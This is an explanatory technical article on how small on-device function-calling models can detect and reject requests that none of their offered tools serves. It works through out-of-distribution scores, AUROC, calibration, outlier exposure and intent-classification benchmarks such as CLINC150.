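# Out-of-distribution detection for small function-calling models: rejecting requests that no tool should answer

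## When a request fits none of the tools a model is offered

Function calling, or tool calling, connects a language model to other software. The model receives a request in ordinary language and a list of tools. It either answers in text or writes a function call, which consists of a tool's name and values for its arguments, and the surrounding software runs the call. This lets the model look up the weather, send a message or switch on a flashlight, which it could not do with text alone. Unlike a plain chatbot, however, it can also call a tool that doesn't fit the request. If someone asks for tomorrow's weather and the only tool on the list sets timers, the model might set a timer.

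Small models, such as those that run on a phone, are prone to calling a tool even when none fits. One obvious remedy to consider is out-of-distribution detection, a branch of machine learning that tries to recognise inputs unlike a model's training data. It can give only limited help with function calling, because being unlike the training data is mostly not the same as fitting no tool.

### One function call, step by step

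Google's guide to function calling with Gemma 4, its family of open models, traces a complete call in which a user asks about the temperature in London. The developer has declared one tool, with a name (get_current_temperature), a one-line description, and one required string parameter, "location". Software turns the declaration into text and places it before the question, so the model reads both as one prompt. OpenAI's developer guide, *Function calling*, says that tool definitions count toward the limit on how much text a model can take in, and suggests offering fewer than 20 functions at the start of a turn.

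The model now writes its output one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, as it would for any prompt. The tokens it produces determine whether it answers in text or calls a tool. A call opens with a special marker, followed by a tool name and arguments in a fixed format, here with "London" as the location. Without that marker, the output is an ordinary text answer. One response can contain no calls, one call or several.

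The parser, a few lines of pattern-matching code, then searches the output for the markers and extracts the function name and arguments. If it finds no call, the user gets the text. If it finds one, the application runs the function, adds the result to the conversation and runs the model again to put the result into a sentence. Because the application executes the call rather than the model, ordinary code can stop a bad call after it is parsed and before it runs. Google tells developers to validate names and arguments at this point.

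In *Extending FunctionGemma for Practical On-Device Mobile Function Calling*, Rezagholizadeh and Samiee (2026) ran this whole loop on a Google Pixel 8 Pro, using a 270-million-parameter model stored in a 285.6-megabyte file. A turn with a call took roughly 13 seconds: nine for the first pass through the model, two for the tool and two for the second pass. A turn without a call ended after the first pass.

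Validation can miss a well-formed call to a tool that doesn't fit the request. Code can confirm that the tool is on the list, that no required argument is missing and that each value has the right type. A call that sets a timer in reply to a weather question passes all of these checks. Lee (2026), in *Selection Is Retrieval, Abstention Is Not*, cites an earlier experiment in which forcing a model's output to follow the grammar of the tool list repaired malformed calls but did not make already well-formed calls more accurate.

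### Small models on phones and in routers

No agreed line separates small models from large ones. *Small Language Models are the Future of Agentic AI* (2025), a position paper, calls a model small if it fits on a common consumer device and responds fast enough to serve one user. In 2025, most models with fewer than 10 billion parameters (the numbers set during training) met that definition. The models discussed here have up to about 4 billion, a size that current phones can run. Apple's two current on-device models are AFM 3 Core, with 3 billion parameters, and AFM 3 Core Advanced, which has 20 billion but uses only 1 to 4 billion at a time and is meant for Apple's most capable hardware. According to Google's *Gemma 4 the new standard for local agentic intelligence on Android*, developers can run the two smallest Gemma 4 models, E2B and E4B, on supported Android devices.

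Running a small model on the phone helps protect privacy, since requests to an assistant often contain names, numbers and private plans. It is also faster, because a local model needs no network connection. On servers, a 7-billion-parameter model is 10 to 30 times cheaper to serve than one with 70 to 175 billion parameters, according to the position paper. Small models also have more to gain from tools. They store less knowledge than large ones, as Ross, Mahabaleshwarkar and Suhara point out in *When2Call* (2025), so they depend more on looking things up.

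Small models are also commonly used as routers, which sit at the front of a larger system, handle easy requests themselves and pass the rest on. Google's *FunctionGemma* (2025) presents its 270-million-parameter model as suited to this job, with common commands handled on the device and harder ones sent to a bigger model. Sharma and Mehta (2025), in *Small Language Models for Agentic Systems*, outline the same design with explicit rules, under which a large model takes over when the small one's uncertainty is too high or its output fails validation. *AgentGate* (2026), a router design for systems of several agents, treats not calling as a separate action and lets the router answer directly, escalate or abstain. All of these designs depend on the small model, or a component beside it, detecting when a request is not one for the local tools, because a router that finds a tool for every request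 never passes any on.

### Two questions about the same request

A model's training distribution is the source of its training examples. For a function-calling model, it covers which requests appear and how often, how people word them, and which tool lists accompany them. An out-of-distribution (OOD) input comes from some other source. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, distinguish two kinds of shift. In a covariate shift, the input looks different but the right answer stays the same, as when a system trained on handwriting is given typed characters. In a semantic shift, the input belongs to a class the model has never seen. Their example is a classifier trained to tell cats from dogs that is given an airplane, for which it has no correct label. Researchers also describe OOD inputs as near or far, depending on how closely they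 resemble the training data.

With the airplane, two different things go wrong at once: the picture is unlike the training data, and none of the available labels fits it. They go together because the set of labels was fixed when training ended. A function-calling model has no such fixed set. It gets its options, the tools, afresh with every request, and as Ross and colleagues note, the tools in use may differ from the tools in training. So there are two questions to ask about a request:

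- Is the request unlike the training data?
- Does any tool on the present list serve it?

Whether a request looks familiar and whether any offered tool can serve it are separate questions, so there are four possible combinations of answers. Adding or removing one tool can change the second answer, even if the request stays exactly the same. A request that no offered tool can serve is out of scope, however familiar it looks.

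| Request | Tool on offer | Like the training data? | Does the tool serve it? | Right response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Set a timer for ten minutes" | Timer | Yes | Yes | Call |
| "Will it rain in London tomorrow?" | Timer | Yes | No | Decline |
| "Mist the orchids at dawn" | Greenhouse control, installed yesterday | No | Yes | Call |
| "Retune the chapel organ to 415 hertz" | Timer | No | No | Decline |

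The rain question is hard for OOD detection because people often ask assistants about the weather, so a detector that uses only the request has no reason to flag it. A detector that uses the whole prompt might flag it, since a weather question paired with only a timer tool may well be rare in many current training sets. But that rarity depends on how people collected the data. A developer could add thousands of such mismatches to the training set, which would make them familiar to the model even though the requests would still be out of scope.

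Mismatches can be much subtler than the one between weather and timers. Ross and colleagues give the example of a model whose only tool searches a database of student records, and a user who asks for the students' grades. The tool matches the topic but cannot provide the grades, which makes it a near-miss tool.

A detector would make the opposite mistake on the orchid request, flagging it even though the user needs a call. Rezagholizadeh and Samiee measured something close to this case. They took a model that Google had fine-tuned (trained further) on seven phone workflows and tested it on fifteen device functions, most of them new to it. The model got 17.2 percent of the requests right, compared with 29.3 percent for the same model before the narrow fine-tuning. A version trained on the fifteen functions reached 76.5 percent. The 17.2 percent did not change when they stopped penalizing omitted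 optional settings, so the model was choosing wrong tools and not just formatting its calls badly. They suggest that it probably kept confidently writing the calls it had learned, such as the one that opens the Wi-Fi settings.

Unfamiliarity can therefore be a sign that the model will get a needed call wrong, but it is a poor reason to conclude that no call is needed. A system that rejected every unfamiliar request would reject requests for each new tool until someone retrained the model.

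In Lee's test, a system that could choose a tool but could not reject all of them usually chose one even when none fit. The test had 600 requests in Korean and English and a catalogue of 70 local actions. The catalogue did not cover 150 of the requests, which should have gone to a server. A retriever, which ranks the actions by how much their descriptions overlap with the request, always has a top-ranked item, and it sent 134 of the 150 to a local action. With a separate check on whether the catalogue covered the request, the number fell to 12.

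### Other reasons not to call

A missing tool is only one reason for a model to hold back, and the others call for different responses.

The model may be able to answer a request without a tool. "How many minutes are there in three hours?" needs only a plain answer, whatever tools are on the list. Lee groups conversational requests like this with the 150 that belong on a server, since a local call would be wrong for both. The model should then reply to the conversational requests, but for the server requests it should admit that it can't help or hand them over. If the list includes a calculator, calling it for the three-hours question is wasteful, but the tool does serve the request.

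A request may fit a tool but lack a required argument. "Set a timer" fits the timer tool but gives no duration, so the request is in scope and the model should ask for the duration. *Arabic Prompts with English Tools* (2026) describes how the Berkeley Function-Calling Leaderboard, a widely used benchmark, tests missing functions and missing parameters as separate categories. In Ross and colleagues' test, a model chooses among four behaviours: answering directly, calling a tool, asking a follow-up question and admitting that it cannot help. Every question in the test needs a tool, so a direct answer is always invented. A test that records only whether the model made a call would give an invented answer the same mark as an admission that the model cannot help.

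Finally, the request may be harmful. A messaging tool can send a threat as easily as a birthday greeting, and a check on whether the tool fits the request will pass both. Rezagholizadeh and Samiee had no adversarial or unsafe requests in their training data, and they recommend requiring Android's permission checks and the user's confirmation before the model makes a call or sends a text message or email.

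### Two errors, and how to score them

A system that tries to stop bad calls can fail in two ways. It can make a false call, which is a call made when no offered tool serves the request, or it can block a good call that the request needed. The harm from a false call varies widely, from a moment wasted on a pointless weather lookup to a message sent to the wrong person, which may be impossible to take back. In Lee's experiment, wrongly chosen actions that change something fell from 269 of the 600 requests to 43 once the separate check was in place.

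Models also sometimes fail to make a needed call even when no check blocks it. In one example from *TOUMAII* (2026), a dataset of good and bad tool-calling responses, the 350-million-parameter model Granite-4.0-350M had a weather tool available but claimed that weather data were unavailable and made no call. The user is no better off than if a check had blocked a good call, but the remedy has to be different because a check can only block calls that the model proposes.

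Such a check, or gate, scores each request or proposed call and compares the score with a threshold. If higher scores mean more suspicion, the gate withholds anything that scores above the threshold. (Many methods produce a confidence score instead, which has to be reversed.) For example, two bad calls might score 0.9 and 0.4, and three good calls 0.5, 0.3 and 0.1. No threshold gets all five right, because one good call scores higher than one bad call. A threshold of 0.6 stops only the bad call at 0.9, while a threshold of 0.35 stops both bad calls but also the good call at 0.5.

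To compare gates without first settling on a threshold, researchers use the AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. The curve plots the share of bad calls caught against the share of good calls blocked as the threshold moves. The area under it equals the probability that a randomly chosen bad call scores higher than a randomly chosen good one, with ties counting as half. For a handful of calls one can work it out by listing the pairs:

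- The bad call at 0.9 scores above all three good calls, which gives 3 pairs in the right order.
- The bad call at 0.4 scores above the good calls at 0.3 and 0.1 but below the one at 0.5, which gives 2 more.

Two bad calls and three good ones make six pairs. The score ranks the bad call higher in five of them, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. An uninformative score gets 0.5, and one that ranks every bad call above every good call gets 1.0.

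The AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so halving all five would leave it at 0.83. It therefore doesn't measure calibration, which is the agreement between stated confidence and the observed frequency of being right. If a calibrated gate gives each of a hundred calls a 90 percent chance of being bad, about 90 of them will be bad. Calibration matters whenever software uses the score itself, for instance to weigh the chance of a mistake against the harm a wrong text message would do.

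Improving calibration does little for the ranking. Lee applied Platt scaling, which fits a smooth curve from raw scores to probabilities, to a gate built on the retriever's scores. Across all requests, the average gap between predicted and observed frequencies shrank from 0.101 to 0.041. On the harder task of telling paraphrased requests that the catalogue covered from requests that it did not, the AUROC went from 0.697 to 0.696. A rising curve changes the scores but keeps their order, so it could not improve the AUROC. A well-calibrated gate can even rank requests no better than chance. Two of the five calls in the worked example are bad, so a gate that gave each call a 40 percent chance of being bad would be perfectly calibrated on those five but have an AUROC of 0.5.

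## Classifier confidence and feature distance, and why they miss unfamiliar input

A gate uses a score to decide which requests to reject, and getting that score from a model that is already running takes the least extra compute. Most research on such scores concerns classifiers, which pick one label from a fixed list. In an assistant, the labels are usually intents, the things a developer expects people to ask for, such as setting a timer or playing music. An intent classifier can run before a function-calling model and reject requests that match none of its intents, but whether it rejects the right ones depends on what its scores measure.

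### From logits to probabilities

An intent classifier first uses an encoder to turn the request into a list of numbers, often several hundred, called a feature vector or embedding. A final layer then computes one number for each intent, called a logit, by multiplying every feature by a learned weight and adding the products. A high logit counts as evidence for that intent.

Logits can take any value, so the classifier passes them through the softmax function to get probabilities. With K intents and logits f₁ to f_K, the probability of intent i is

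pᵢ = exp(fᵢ) / (exp(f₁) + exp(f₂) + … + exp(f_K))

The exponential makes every term positive, and the division makes the K probabilities add up to 1. They add up to 1 for any request at all, even one that has nothing to do with the intents, because the formula reserves no share for "none of these". Ordinary training doesn't correct this. It raises the probability of the right intent on labelled examples, and every one of those examples belongs to one of the K intents. (Language models pick their next token with the same function, over a vocabulary of many thousands of tokens.)

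### Six scores

Four of the common OOD scores use the logits. The other two compare the feature vector h with the feature vectors of the training examples.

| Score | Formula | Suspicious when |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax probability | largest pᵢ | low |
| Entropy | −(p₁ log p₁ + … + p_K log p_K) | high |
| Maximum logit | largest fᵢ | low |
| Negative energy, or log-sum-exp | log(exp(f₁) + … + exp(f_K)) | low |
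| Mahalanobis distance (squared) | smallest value, over intents c, of (h − μ_c)ᵀ S⁻¹ (h − μ_c) | high |
| Nearest-neighbour distance | distance from h to its k-th closest training vector | high |

The maximum softmax probability is the simplest score. Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016) proposed it as a baseline for later methods in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*. Their classifier of handwritten digits was badly overconfident on random noise, giving its chosen digit an average probability of 91 percent. Real digits mostly got even higher probabilities, so the score was still useful for ranking inputs and separated digits from noise with an AUROC of 0.90.

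Entropy measures how evenly the probability is spread over the intents. It is zero when one intent has all the probability and largest when all intents are equally likely. Hendrycks and Gimpel tried a constant minus the entropy as a score and found that it performed much like the maximum probability. They trace the use of entropy to older work, including a 1997 paper by Williams and Renals.

*Scaling Out-of-Distribution Detection for Real-World Settings* (Hendrycks, Basart and colleagues, 2019) proposed the maximum logit, which skips the softmax step. *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts* (Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier, 2025) reports that this makes little difference with ten classes, but that the maximum logit can do much better on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in a thousand classes. *Energy-based Out-of-distribution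 Detection* (Liu, Owens and colleagues, 2020) introduced the energy score. Energy is minus the log-sum-exp in the table, so familiar inputs should have low energy. The log-sum-exp is a smoothed version of the maximum logit. It is always a little larger, and the difference grows when several logits are close to the top.

Kimin Lee and colleagues introduced the Mahalanobis score in 2018. It treats the training examples of each intent as a cloud around their average, μ_c, and uses the covariance matrix S to describe how far the clouds spread in each direction. Suppose timer requests have a standard deviation of 2 along one feature and 0.5 along another. A request 2 units from the average along the first feature is one standard deviation away and looks ordinary, but a request 2 units away along the second is four standard deviations away. The plain distance is the same for both, while the squared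 Mahalanobis distances are 1 and 16 (if the two features vary independently). Nearest-neighbour distance, which Yiyou Sun and colleagues proposed in 2022, makes no assumption about the shape of the clouds, but the system must keep the feature vectors of the training examples, or a sample of them, available when it runs.

### Four requests and three intents

The logit-based scores can rank the same two requests differently by how suspicious they are. The table gives made-up logits for a three-intent classifier (timer, alarm, music) on one familiar request and three unfamiliar ones.

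| Request | Familiar? | Logits (timer, alarm, music) | Top probability | Entropy | Largest logit | Log-sum-exp |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Wake me in twenty minutes" | Yes | 6, 5.8, 0 | 0.55 | 0.70 | 6 | 6.60 |
| "Retune the chapel organ to 415 hertz" | No | 1, 0, 4 | 0.94 | 0.27 | 4 | 4.07 |
| "Write a limerick about alarms, timers and songs" | No | 6, 6, 6 | 0.33 | 1.10 | 6 | 7.10 |
| "Why does a 555 timer chip drift?" | No | 7, 1, 0 | 0.997 | 0.02 | 7 | 7.00 |

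The wake-up request is familiar but ambiguous, since either a timer or an alarm would work, so its top softmax probability is only 0.55. The organ request is only weakly related to music, but it scores 0.94 because no other tool fits it nearly as well. A threshold of 0.7 therefore rejects the wake-up request and accepts the organ request, and any threshold high enough to reject the organ request also rejects the wake-up request. Entropy also ranks the two in the wrong order. The maximum logit and the energy score rank them correctly, and a log-sum-exp threshold of 5 would separate them.

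Softmax fails here because it ignores any constant added to all the logits. Adding 10 to each of the organ request's logits gives 11, 10 and 14. Every exponential grows by the same factor, exp(10), which cancels in the division, so the top probability is still 0.94. The log-sum-exp, by contrast, rises by exactly 10. Liu and colleagues express the relation as an identity:

log(largest pᵢ) = largest fᵢ − log-sum-exp

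For the organ request this is 4 − 4.07 = −0.07, and for the wake-up request 6 − 6.60 = −0.60. Both terms on the right tend to be higher for familiar inputs, so subtracting one from the other removes much of the information that could separate familiar inputs from unfamiliar ones. One of the paper's real examples compares a photograph from the classifier's own test set with a picture of a house number, which the classifier had not trained on. The top probabilities were 1.0 and 0.99, but the log-sum-exps were 11.19 and 7.11.

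The energy score fails on the other two requests. The limerick mentions all three intents, and the evidence for each gives it a higher log-sum-exp than the familiar request. Softmax correctly rates the limerick as less familiar because its probabilities are spread evenly. The question about the timer chip contains a word that the classifier has learned to treat as strong evidence for one intent, and all four logit-based scores rate it as more familiar than the request to be woken up.

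The energy score also depends on the overall level of the logits, which training doesn't directly control. The usual training loss is minus the log of the correct intent's probability, so it too stays the same when a constant is added to all logits. Liu and colleagues argue that training still lowers the energy of familiar inputs. Each training step raises the correct logit by as much as it lowers the others in total. The log-sum-exp depends mostly on the largest logit, so it rises on examples that the classifier already gets right. This is a reason to expect a high log-sum-exp on training data, but it doesn't limit how high the value can be on inputs that the classifier has never seen.

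LogitGap, a more recent score from Liang, Hou and colleagues (2025) in *Revisiting Logit Distributions for Reliable Out-of-Distribution Detection*, is designed to discard the constant. It subtracts the average of the remaining logits from the largest one. The organ request in the example scores 3.5 and the wake-up request 3.1, again the wrong order. Yet Liang and colleagues report state-of-the-art results with LogitGap on image benchmarks, so the overall level of the logits can't be the only useful signal in real networks.

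### Confidence far from the training data

The logits in the table are invented, but many networks provably become more confident as inputs get more extreme. Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf studied networks built from rectified linear units (ReLUs) in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (2018). A ReLU leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. A network built from ReLUs divides the space of possible inputs into finitely many regions, and within each region, every logit is a linear function of the input plus a constant.

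Multiplying an input x by a growing number α moves the point αx outward along a straight line. After crossing finitely many borders, the point stays in one region, where each logit changes at a constant rate as α grows. The gap between the fastest-rising logit and the others widens without limit, so the fastest-rising logit's softmax probability approaches 1. With two classes and a gap equal to α, the probability is 0.73 at α = 1, 0.993 at α = 5 and 0.99995 at α = 10. The theorem holds for almost every starting point, provided that no two classes have identical weights in the outer region. Dividing all logits by a fixed "temperature", a common way to soften overconfident probabilities, only delays the rise toward 1. The energy score fails along the same line whenever the leading logit is rising, because the log-sum-exp rises with it. Feature distance usually does better, since the features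 tend to leave the training clouds as well.

Hein and colleagues checked this by scaling up random noise images until a classifier gave one class a probability of 99.9 percent. The median scaling factor was 1.5 for a classifier of handwritten digits, 8.1 for one trained on CIFAR-10 (small photographs in ten classes) and 28.1 for one trained on house numbers. The theorem requires inputs that can grow without bound, whereas pixel values have a fixed range. But even when the researchers clipped the scaled images to that range, the classifiers gave at least 98.7 percent of them a confidence above 95 percent.

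The theorem applies only partly to text. It relies on multiplying the input by ever larger numbers, which can't be done to a sentence. Most current text encoders are also transformers, whose attention and normalisation layers are not piecewise linear, so the proof doesn't cover them. Many encoders also scale every embedding to length 1. If a linear final layer follows, each logit is at most the length of that intent's weight vector plus a constant. This limits both the gaps between logits and the top probability.

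That ceiling can be very high, though. Suppose the three intents have perpendicular weight vectors of length 10 and no added constants. An embedding that points along one of them gets logits of 10, 0 and 0, and a top probability of 0.9999. An embedding whose cosine similarities to the three vectors are 0.5, 0.1 and 0 gets logits of 5, 1 and 0, and a top probability of 0.98. The squares of those similarities sum to 0.26, so 74 percent of the embedding's squared length lies in directions the final layer ignores. Normalising the embedding prevents the unlimited growth in the theorem, but a classifier can still be 98 percent confident about a request that is mostly about something else.

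Normalisation seems to help the distance scores. Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier recount that Mahalanobis distance worked on small image collections but was unstable on ImageNet until later work fixed much of the problem by normalising the features. *Don't Collapse Your Features* (2026) also gets good results by combining Mahalanobis distance with normalised features, and finds that a training penalty that forces each class into a tight cluster makes detection worse. But in Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier's benchmark, scores based on class centres and class boundaries became more competitive as the clusters tightened. *Beyond the Class Subspace* (2026) describes a related problem in classifiers trained on a single narrow domain, whose features shrink to a few dimensions. An intent classifier for one product may well have this problem.

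### What the scores measure

Li and colleagues argued in July 2025 that no adjustment to these formulas can solve the problem, because neither kind of score measures whether an input came from a different distribution. A distance score measures whether the input's features are far from those seen in training, and a logit-based score measures whether the classifier is unsure which known label to assign. They showed cases where these scores misclassify inputs as in or out of distribution.

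In one experiment, a ResNet-18, a standard image network, trained only on airplanes, cats and trucks, classified them with 95 percent accuracy. It was then tested on dogs. The network could tell cats from trucks by features that dogs share, so it didn't have to learn what distinguishes cats from dogs. The dogs' features nearly coincided with the cats', and Mahalanobis distance separated dogs from the three known classes with an AUROC of 0.537, barely above chance. An intent classifier could fail in the same way. If mentioning a duration is enough to tell timer requests from music requests, the features of "Extend my parking by ten minutes" may fall among those of timer requests.

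Better distance formulas can't recover a difference that the features don't contain. To estimate how much of the difference the features do contain, Li and colleagues trained a linear classifier, which they call an oracle, to separate the features of known images from those of OOD images. It was trained on labelled examples of both, which no real detector gets. On ImageNet networks and difficult OOD images, even the oracle couldn't separate the two groups cleanly. They call its remaining error irreducible for any method that uses those features. This is a slight overstatement, because a linear classifier can only draw a flat boundary and a curved one might do better, but the oracle is still a generous estimate of what a detector without labels can achieve.

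Mahalanobis distance fell well short of the oracle, and irrelevant features explained much of the gap. Keeping only the combinations of features that best detected a given OOD dataset raised the AUROC by more than 10 percentage points on average. But those combinations made detection worse on other datasets, so a developer who doesn't know what unfamiliar requests will look like can't choose the right features in advance.

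Logit-based scores have a different weakness. As with the wake-up request, a classifier can be uncertain about familiar input because more than one label fits. Many ImageNet photographs show several objects, and classifiers were much less certain about these photographs, although they came from the distribution the classifiers had trained on. The AUROC for telling them from truly new classes was only about 0.6. Networks were also so confident about pictures of striped textures, a class they had never seen, that the scores did little better than chance.

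A common measure of such failures is the false positive rate at 95 percent (FPR95), the share of OOD inputs that pass when the threshold is set to pass 95 percent of familiar inputs. Across 14 image networks and three OOD collections, the maximum softmax probability had an average FPR95 of 66.5 percent.

They also ran one test on text, with BART, a language model trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another. At the same threshold, about 95 percent of examples from a second dataset, SNLI, and between 83 and 88 percent of those from a third, QNLI, passed as familiar. The SNLI result is less serious than it looks, because a system that accepted those examples might well have answered them correctly. SNLI's sentences come from image captions, but its labels are the same three that BART had learned, so this is a covariate shift.

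Li and colleagues argue that even the exact probability density of an input, a measure of how common such inputs are in the training data, would be the wrong quantity to use in place of these scores. They say detection depends on how likely an input is under the OOD distribution compared with the training distribution. This counters part of Liu and colleagues' defence of the energy score, which is that it tracks the density. In Li and colleagues' example, familiar inputs follow a bell curve centred on 0 and OOD inputs follow one centred on 2, both with standard deviation 1. A detector that uses the exact density flags inputs far from 0 on either side and gets an AUROC of 0.86. A model that wrongly places the familiar inputs far to the left flags the inputs furthest to the right and gets 0.92. It scores higher despite describing the training data very badly, because its error happens to favour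 the side where these OOD inputs lie.

### Outlier exposure, an added class, ensembles and scale

If a classifier has no reason to learn what separates known from unknown inputs, one remedy is to give it a reason. Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich proposed outlier exposure in 2018. During training the classifier sees ordinary labelled examples along with a collection of outliers, and a second term in the loss pushes its probabilities on the outliers towards an even spread:

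loss = (error on labelled examples) + λ × (distance from equal probabilities on outliers)

Here λ sets the weight given to the outliers. Liu and colleagues built a version that instead pushes apart the energies of in-distribution inputs and outliers. Both methods were tested on a CIFAR-10 classifier, with 80 Million Tiny Images, a collection of web pictures, as the outliers. Average FPR95 fell from 51 percent with softmax alone to 8.5 percent with ordinary outlier exposure, and from 33 percent with energy alone to 3.3 percent with the energy version.

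Those gains are large, but researchers disagree about how well they carry over to new kinds of outliers. Li and colleagues found that outlier exposure improved the detection of most new classes but not of handwritten digits, which look very different from the photographs used as outliers. It also lowered accuracy by more than 10 percent on familiar classes in changed conditions, such as blurred or noisy pictures, because the classifier had learned to give low confidence to a wide range of images. Hein and colleagues saw a similar limit when they used noise as the outliers. Their CIFAR-10 classifier's average confidence dropped from 0.80 to 0.26 on house numbers but stayed at 0.76 on photographs from CIFAR-100, a related collection with other classes.

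Diers and Pigorsch (2022) are more optimistic in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Using Outlier Detection Methods*. They trained a separate model on the classifier's output probabilities, using pictures of food as the only outliers in training. They report that it generalised well to other unfamiliar images, such as textures and house numbers. Leaving the classifier unchanged also avoids the loss of accuracy. But the separate model uses only the output probabilities, so it can't flag an unfamiliar input whose probabilities look like those of a familiar one, as with the question about the timer chip.

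Another option is to add a label for everything else. An ideal classifier trained on equal numbers of familiar and outlier examples would learn the probability p(x | familiar) / (p(x | familiar) + p(x | outlier)). This is much closer to the right quantity, but only for the outliers in the training set. Li and colleagues trained a network on keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as the "unseen" class. It recognised bottles and cans as unseen, since they resemble cups, but failed to accurately categorise hamsters and mice, which were closer to porcupines. The usefulness of an assistant's "none of these" intent likewise depends largely on how varied its training examples are.

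Ensembles detect unfamiliar input by measuring disagreement between separately trained networks, which should agree where the training data determine the answer and differ where they don't. This disagreement reflects epistemic uncertainty. Li and colleagues object that epistemic uncertainty shrinks as the training data grow, while unfamiliar inputs remain just as possible. They demonstrated this with a single linear layer on fixed features, where more data made detection worse. That result doesn't settle the question for larger networks, because a linear layer has so few parameters that enough data will determine its predictions on every input. A flexible network can match the training data perfectly and still behave in many different ways elsewhere, so separately trained copies may go on disagreeing about unfamiliar inputs. But the copies may also share features that don't distinguish a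 dog from a cat, and so all classify the dog as a cat.

Detection improves slowly with scale. In the hardest test by Li and colleagues, which used new classes that resemble those in ImageNet, the FPR95 of the maximum softmax probability fell from 83 percent for a small ResNet-18 to 56 percent for ViT-G/14 DINOv2, a very large network pretrained on images from across the internet. With the maximum logit, it fell from 85 to 45 percent. Even for the large network, the oracle still left more than 5 percent error. Some of the biggest improvements came from networks whose pretraining data had included the supposedly unseen classes, so part of the gain comes from less of the input being unfamiliar. That still helps someone building an assistant, because the training data of a broadly pretrained text encoder already covers most topics.

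### Benchmark results and replies

These scores can still be useful. Hendrycks and Gimpel got an AUROC of 0.95 when a movie-review classifier had to spot reviews of other products, and the same result when a classifier of 40 news topics had to spot 12 others. Their networks were very simple by today's standards. The AUROC fell as the unfamiliar text became more similar to the training text. It was 0.75 when a classifier of 15 newsgroup topics had to spot 5 others, and 0.61 for a program that labels parts of speech, trained on the *Wall Street Journal* and tested on blogs. That program's average confidence on the blogs was 93 percent.

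The choice of score matters less than the worked example might suggest. In tests by Liu and colleagues, energy beat softmax on average but had a lower AUROC on two of the six OOD datasets, textures and house numbers. Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier compared many scores across networks and found that the best ones depended on the geometry of the learned features and on how far the new inputs were from the training data. They could predict a shortlist of good scores for a new network by measuring its features, without any OOD examples. A developer can therefore make an informed choice, but no score is reliable for every classifier.

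Two papers from 2026 are directly relevant to the claim that the whole approach is misconceived. *Decodable but Not Detectable* (Balachandran, 2026) responds to it explicitly and shows that some apparent failures are mistakes in the test. A detector for unfamiliar documents had an AUROC of 0.326, much worse than chance. The test counted memos as unfamiliar, although the model had trained on memos and the detector's reference set included them. After retraining without memos, the AUROC was 0.911, and plain Mahalanobis distance reached 0.937. The dog experiment might have suggested that such good results were impossible on a class close to the known ones.

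Yet Balachandran also found that, over 19 corrected tests, the oracle, a linear classifier with access to labels, separated familiar from unfamiliar input with AUROCs between 0.87 and 1.00, and no detector without labels matched it. In a text test that held out a newsgroup about Macintosh hardware, the detectors scored between 0.51 and 0.60, while the oracle scored 0.88. The features contained the information needed to separate the inputs, but the detectors had no labels to indicate which part of the features to use.

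*Mining the Shadows* (Denipitiyage, Menon and colleagues, 2026) offers a partial counterargument. A picture of a dog usually raises a classifier's scores for related animals too, so a "dog" label with low scores for wolf and coyote is suspicious. The researchers train a second network to reproduce the first one's whole pattern of probabilities, including the ranking of the losing classes. On CIFAR-10, this roughly halved the FPR95 compared with ordinary training, for both near and far inputs. They also prove, under a simplified model of the data, that such training gives familiar and unfamiliar inputs different patterns. Logits can therefore carry more information about unfamiliarity than ordinary training gives them. However, they note that the best detectors on OpenOOD, a standard set of benchmarks, still wrongly flag about 30 percent of familiar inputs. The method is also likely to help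 less in a small assistant, because with three intents there are only two losing classes to rank.

How much these errors matter depends on what the score is for. Yang, Zhang and Russakovsky (2024), in *ImageNet-OOD*, distinguish detecting new classes from detecting failures, and *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* argues that a safety monitor should be judged by the wrong predictions it discards, whether or not the inputs were unfamiliar. By that standard, the softmax score still wrongly accepted the organ request, but it correctly flagged "Wake me in twenty minutes". The classifier gave its first choice for that request a probability of only 55 percent, and the assistant should ask whether the user wants a timer or an alarm.

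## Screening requests before they reach the model

A gate can reject a request before the function-calling model reads it, which saves time as well as preventing bad calls. On the phone that Rezagholizadeh and Samiee used, the model's first pass took about nine seconds, while a small classifier needs a few milliseconds. Because the model has not yet proposed a call, the gate can use only the request, usually as an embedding, and whatever its developer stored beforehand, such as example requests or the embeddings of tool descriptions.

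### CLINC150

Many tests of such gates use CLINC150, a dataset that Larson, Mahendran and colleagues (2019) introduced in *An Evaluation Dataset for Intent Classification and Out-of-Scope Prediction*. The dataset contains 22,500 requests for 150 intents in ten domains, including banking, travel and cooking, and 1,200 out-of-scope requests that match none of these intents. The test portion has 30 requests for each intent and 1,000 out-of-scope requests.

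Crowd workers wrote all of the requests. Some of the out-of-scope requests are mistakes that workers wrote for one of the intents but that didn't match any. Workers wrote others in response to prompts about topics found on sites such as Quora and Wikipedia. Only about 69 percent of the requests written for prompts meant to produce out-of-scope requests were out of scope. The out-of-scope requests in the dataset include "how are my sports teams doing" and "create a contact labeled mom".

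Some labels are wrong, so a difference of a point or so between methods means little. For example, *Agentic Clustering* (2026) points out that "give me the weather forecast for today" is labelled out of scope, although weather is one of the 150 intents.

### An intent classifier with an extra class

The simplest gate is an intent classifier with one extra class, which the developer trains on requests that fit none of the intents. If the extra class scores highest, the gate rejects the request. Otherwise, it passes the request to the function-calling model.

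Larson and colleagues trained the text encoder BERT with an extra class for out-of-scope requests. With 100 out-of-scope training examples, it assigned 96.9 percent of in-scope requests to the right intent but caught only 40.3 percent of out-of-scope ones. With 250 examples, it caught 59.2 percent. Without the extra class, rejecting requests whose top probability fell below a threshold caught 52.3 percent.

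In *When Do LLMs Replace Fine-Tuned NLU?*, Rodrigues and Vas (2026) compared trained classifiers with Claude Haiku 4.5, a language model that Anthropic runs in the cloud. They trained RoBERTa, an encoder similar to BERT, on the version of CLINC150 with 250 out-of-scope examples. Claude Haiku had no training examples, only a prompt that listed the intents and allowed "out of scope" as an answer. The table also includes a simple classifier based on word counts. The table's fourth column is calculated from the recall and F1 scores in the paper, which does not report it directly.

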